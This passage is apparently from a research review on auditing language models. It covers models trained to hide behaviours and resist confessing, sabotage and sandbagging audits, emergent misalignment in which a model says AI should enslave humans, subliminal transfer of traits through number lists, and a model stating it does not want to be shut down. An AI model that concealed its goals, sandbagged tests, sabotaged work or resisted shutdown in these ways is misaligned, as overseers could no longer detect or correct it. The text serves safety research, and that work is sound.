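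Inside that model, the researchers found a pattern that was active both when the model exploited a preference and when it processed the invented documents. This time the sparse autoencoder had never processed the documents. But in the original Llama the same pattern responds to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they don't know whether finding the pattern would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

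In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested AI auditors on many more faults but gave them no tool to search the training data. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which made 56 models. An auditor that could only chat identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

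Auditors' success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or altered a model's activations raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

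Small audits can't show how well these methods would work on a real fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, used ten models and only one team of auditors. The researchers first used some of the most promising internal inspection methods after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming, so the methods' success is weak evidence that they would have worked during the game.

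### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The invented documents described what the hidden-objective model would do, but in other experiments the result was hard to predict from the training data. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. A reader of these examples would have expected the model to write unsafe code.

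The model wrote unsafe code, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

In a comparison run, the researchers kept the unsafe code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore wasn't enough to predict the effect, because the effect also depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

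Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training of this kind. One pattern that became more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it improved the behaviour of the misaligned models.

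This analysis also helps to correct the history by suggesting that GPT-4o formed the pattern during its first training on human writing, before it was trained on the unsafe code. Training on the 6,000 examples seems to have strengthened the existing pattern, which would explain why such narrow training had such broad effects. The researchers could find the pattern by inspection only because they already had a misaligned model to compare with the original. Their interventions show that the pattern influences the behaviour, but they don't rule out other causes.

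### Traits passed on through numbers

A careful reader could see that something was wrong with the unsafe code, but in "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues passed on a trait through data that gave no visible sign of it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed replies containing anything other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

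A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data when asked to. But the traits generally didn't pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that the student has to start with the same weights as the teacher, or similar ones.

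The network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why it could matter that the teacher and student start with the same weights. For an input of 1, its ordinary output is *u* × *v*. Suppose that *u* also determines its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and then raising the teacher's *u* to 1.1 changes its ordinary output to 1.1. Training the student by gradient descent to match this output raises both its weights to about 1.05, so its preference for owls increases slightly. A student that starts at (−1, −1) has the same ordinary output at first, but the same training moves both its weights to about −1.05, so its preference for owls decreases slightly.

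Both students learned from the same number, 1.1, and neither received any information about owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and training moves the teacher slightly, then a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, can't move the student in the opposite direction:

teacher's change · student's change ≥ 0

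The dot means multiplying the two changes for each weight and adding the products. The proof doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because the teacher there got its preference from an instruction rather than from training.

Reading the training data did not reveal the trait here, but asking the student about animals did. A fuller history would have helped by recording which model wrote the numbers and which weights the student started from. Someone who knew about subliminal learning could then have suspected that the student shared the teacher's preferences, but could have identified the animal only if the record also included the teacher's instruction.

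### The same answers under different instructions

A complete copy of the answers a model learned to give would also leave out the instructions that came with them, and those instructions can change what the model learns. In "Inoculation Prompting" (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, each example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the researchers later left out the instruction, that model still used capitals but answered in English.

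They suggest that the instruction works by making Spanish less surprising. In the usual training method, each step raises a model's score for the correct word in proportion to

1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Nothing in the instruction makes capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

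The method also reduced emergent misalignment when an instruction during training told the model to be malicious, and it reduced the transfer of traits by subliminal learning. As with Anthropic's models that had permission to cheat, the rewarded outputs alone describe the training poorly, because the same answer can teach a model different things depending on what it already expected. The instructions don't guarantee the result either, since a model trained this way may still show the unwanted trait when a later prompt encourages it.

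### Reading the training from the finished model

In "Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences" (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues instead inferred what a model had been trained on from its activations. They gave a model and its further-trained version the same ordinary text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over the first few words. Adding this average back to the model's activations made it write text similar to what it had been trained on, even when the prompt was about something else. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, might start writing about cakes.

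An AI agent that could see these differences was much better at identifying the training topic than one that could only prompt the model. The method worked on several kinds of model, including some from research on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. But Minder and colleagues suspected that narrow training had left unusually obvious traces, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed them.

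In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this readability depends on how a model learned its quirk. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

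The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. Those that learned the quirk during a normal stage of training, along with that stage's usual material, were often among the hardest. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, using a different base model each time to avoid subliminal learning. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these new models, compared with 41.1% for models trained by the seven methods. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

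Minder's finding that mixing in ordinary text reliably hides a quirk did not replicate. In eight comparisons using that tool, adding an equal amount of unrelated text made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier to find in two, and had little effect in four. The best results usually required comparison with the original model, and auditors of a new commercial model may have no suitable original.

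Training can therefore leave very different traces in two models that behave almost identically. A tool may find a planted quirk only because the researchers planted it in a way that is easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in medical models. Measures meant to capture a test model's realism correlated with how easily it could be audited, but the paper didn't show that realism itself affects how easy a model is to audit.

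Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied ordinary models with no planted quirks. An AI investigator looked for strange behaviour and changed the prompt to see what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b". The names had apparently misled the model about what the code did.

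The researchers then asked another AI to predict the effects of such changes, with or without tools for reading the model's activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions, though all had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Predicting these effects is a different task from finding a hidden fault, so this result doesn't contradict those successes. The tools' output often included descriptions of both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never of a causal link between them.

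### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Someone who finds a strange behaviour in a model can use data attribution to look for the training examples that produced it. Barez and colleagues describe several methods, including searching the data for passages that match the model's output word for word, retraining the model on different subsets of the data, and estimating each example's effect from the slopes used in gradient descent.

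In "Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" (2020), Garima Pruthi and colleagues used saved checkpoints for this. For a network with one weight, the effect of a single step on an example is roughly

reduction in test error ≈ step size × slope for the training example × slope for the test

Suppose the slopes are 2 for the training example and 3 for the test, and the step size is 0.01. Training on the example lowers the weight by 0.02 (0.01 × 2), which lowers the error on the test by about 0.06 (0.02 × 3). With many weights, the method adds up these products across the weights and then across different points in training.

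Biderman and colleagues say researchers often confuse an example's effect in one actual run with its average effect over many. The two can differ widely. Suppose a network has one weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to that example's target. The targets are 8, 0 and 0. Without the example whose target is 8, the weight would stay at 0, so the final weight equals that example's effect. If that example comes first, the weight goes to 4, then 2, then 1, so the effect is 1. The effect is 2 if the example comes second and 4 if it comes last. Over many runs in random orders, the average effect is about 2.3.

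An engineer deciding whether to use the example in the next model needs its average effect across training orders, but explaining why this model has its present weight requires the figure for the actual order. Neither figure is much use when many examples teach the same thing. In one of its two training methods, AuditBench used 40,000 documents to teach each behaviour. Removing any one of them would probably change almost nothing, although together they produced the behaviour.

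Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a slope-based method to models with up to 52 billion weights in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023). When the largest model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, one of the highest-scoring passages came from a science-fiction story about a computer. For a much smaller model, the top passages mostly shared words with its answer. This suggests the larger model drew on the theme of a passage as well as its wording. But the scores estimate what a small change to the data would do near the finished weights, so they don't exactly measure either kind of effect.

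Internal inspection can help narrow the search for a fault's source in the training data, as it did with one fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it had inferred from weak evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such examples could do better in training by guessing the prompt's original language. Engineers would have to compare training runs with and without these examples to measure how much of the switching the examples caused.
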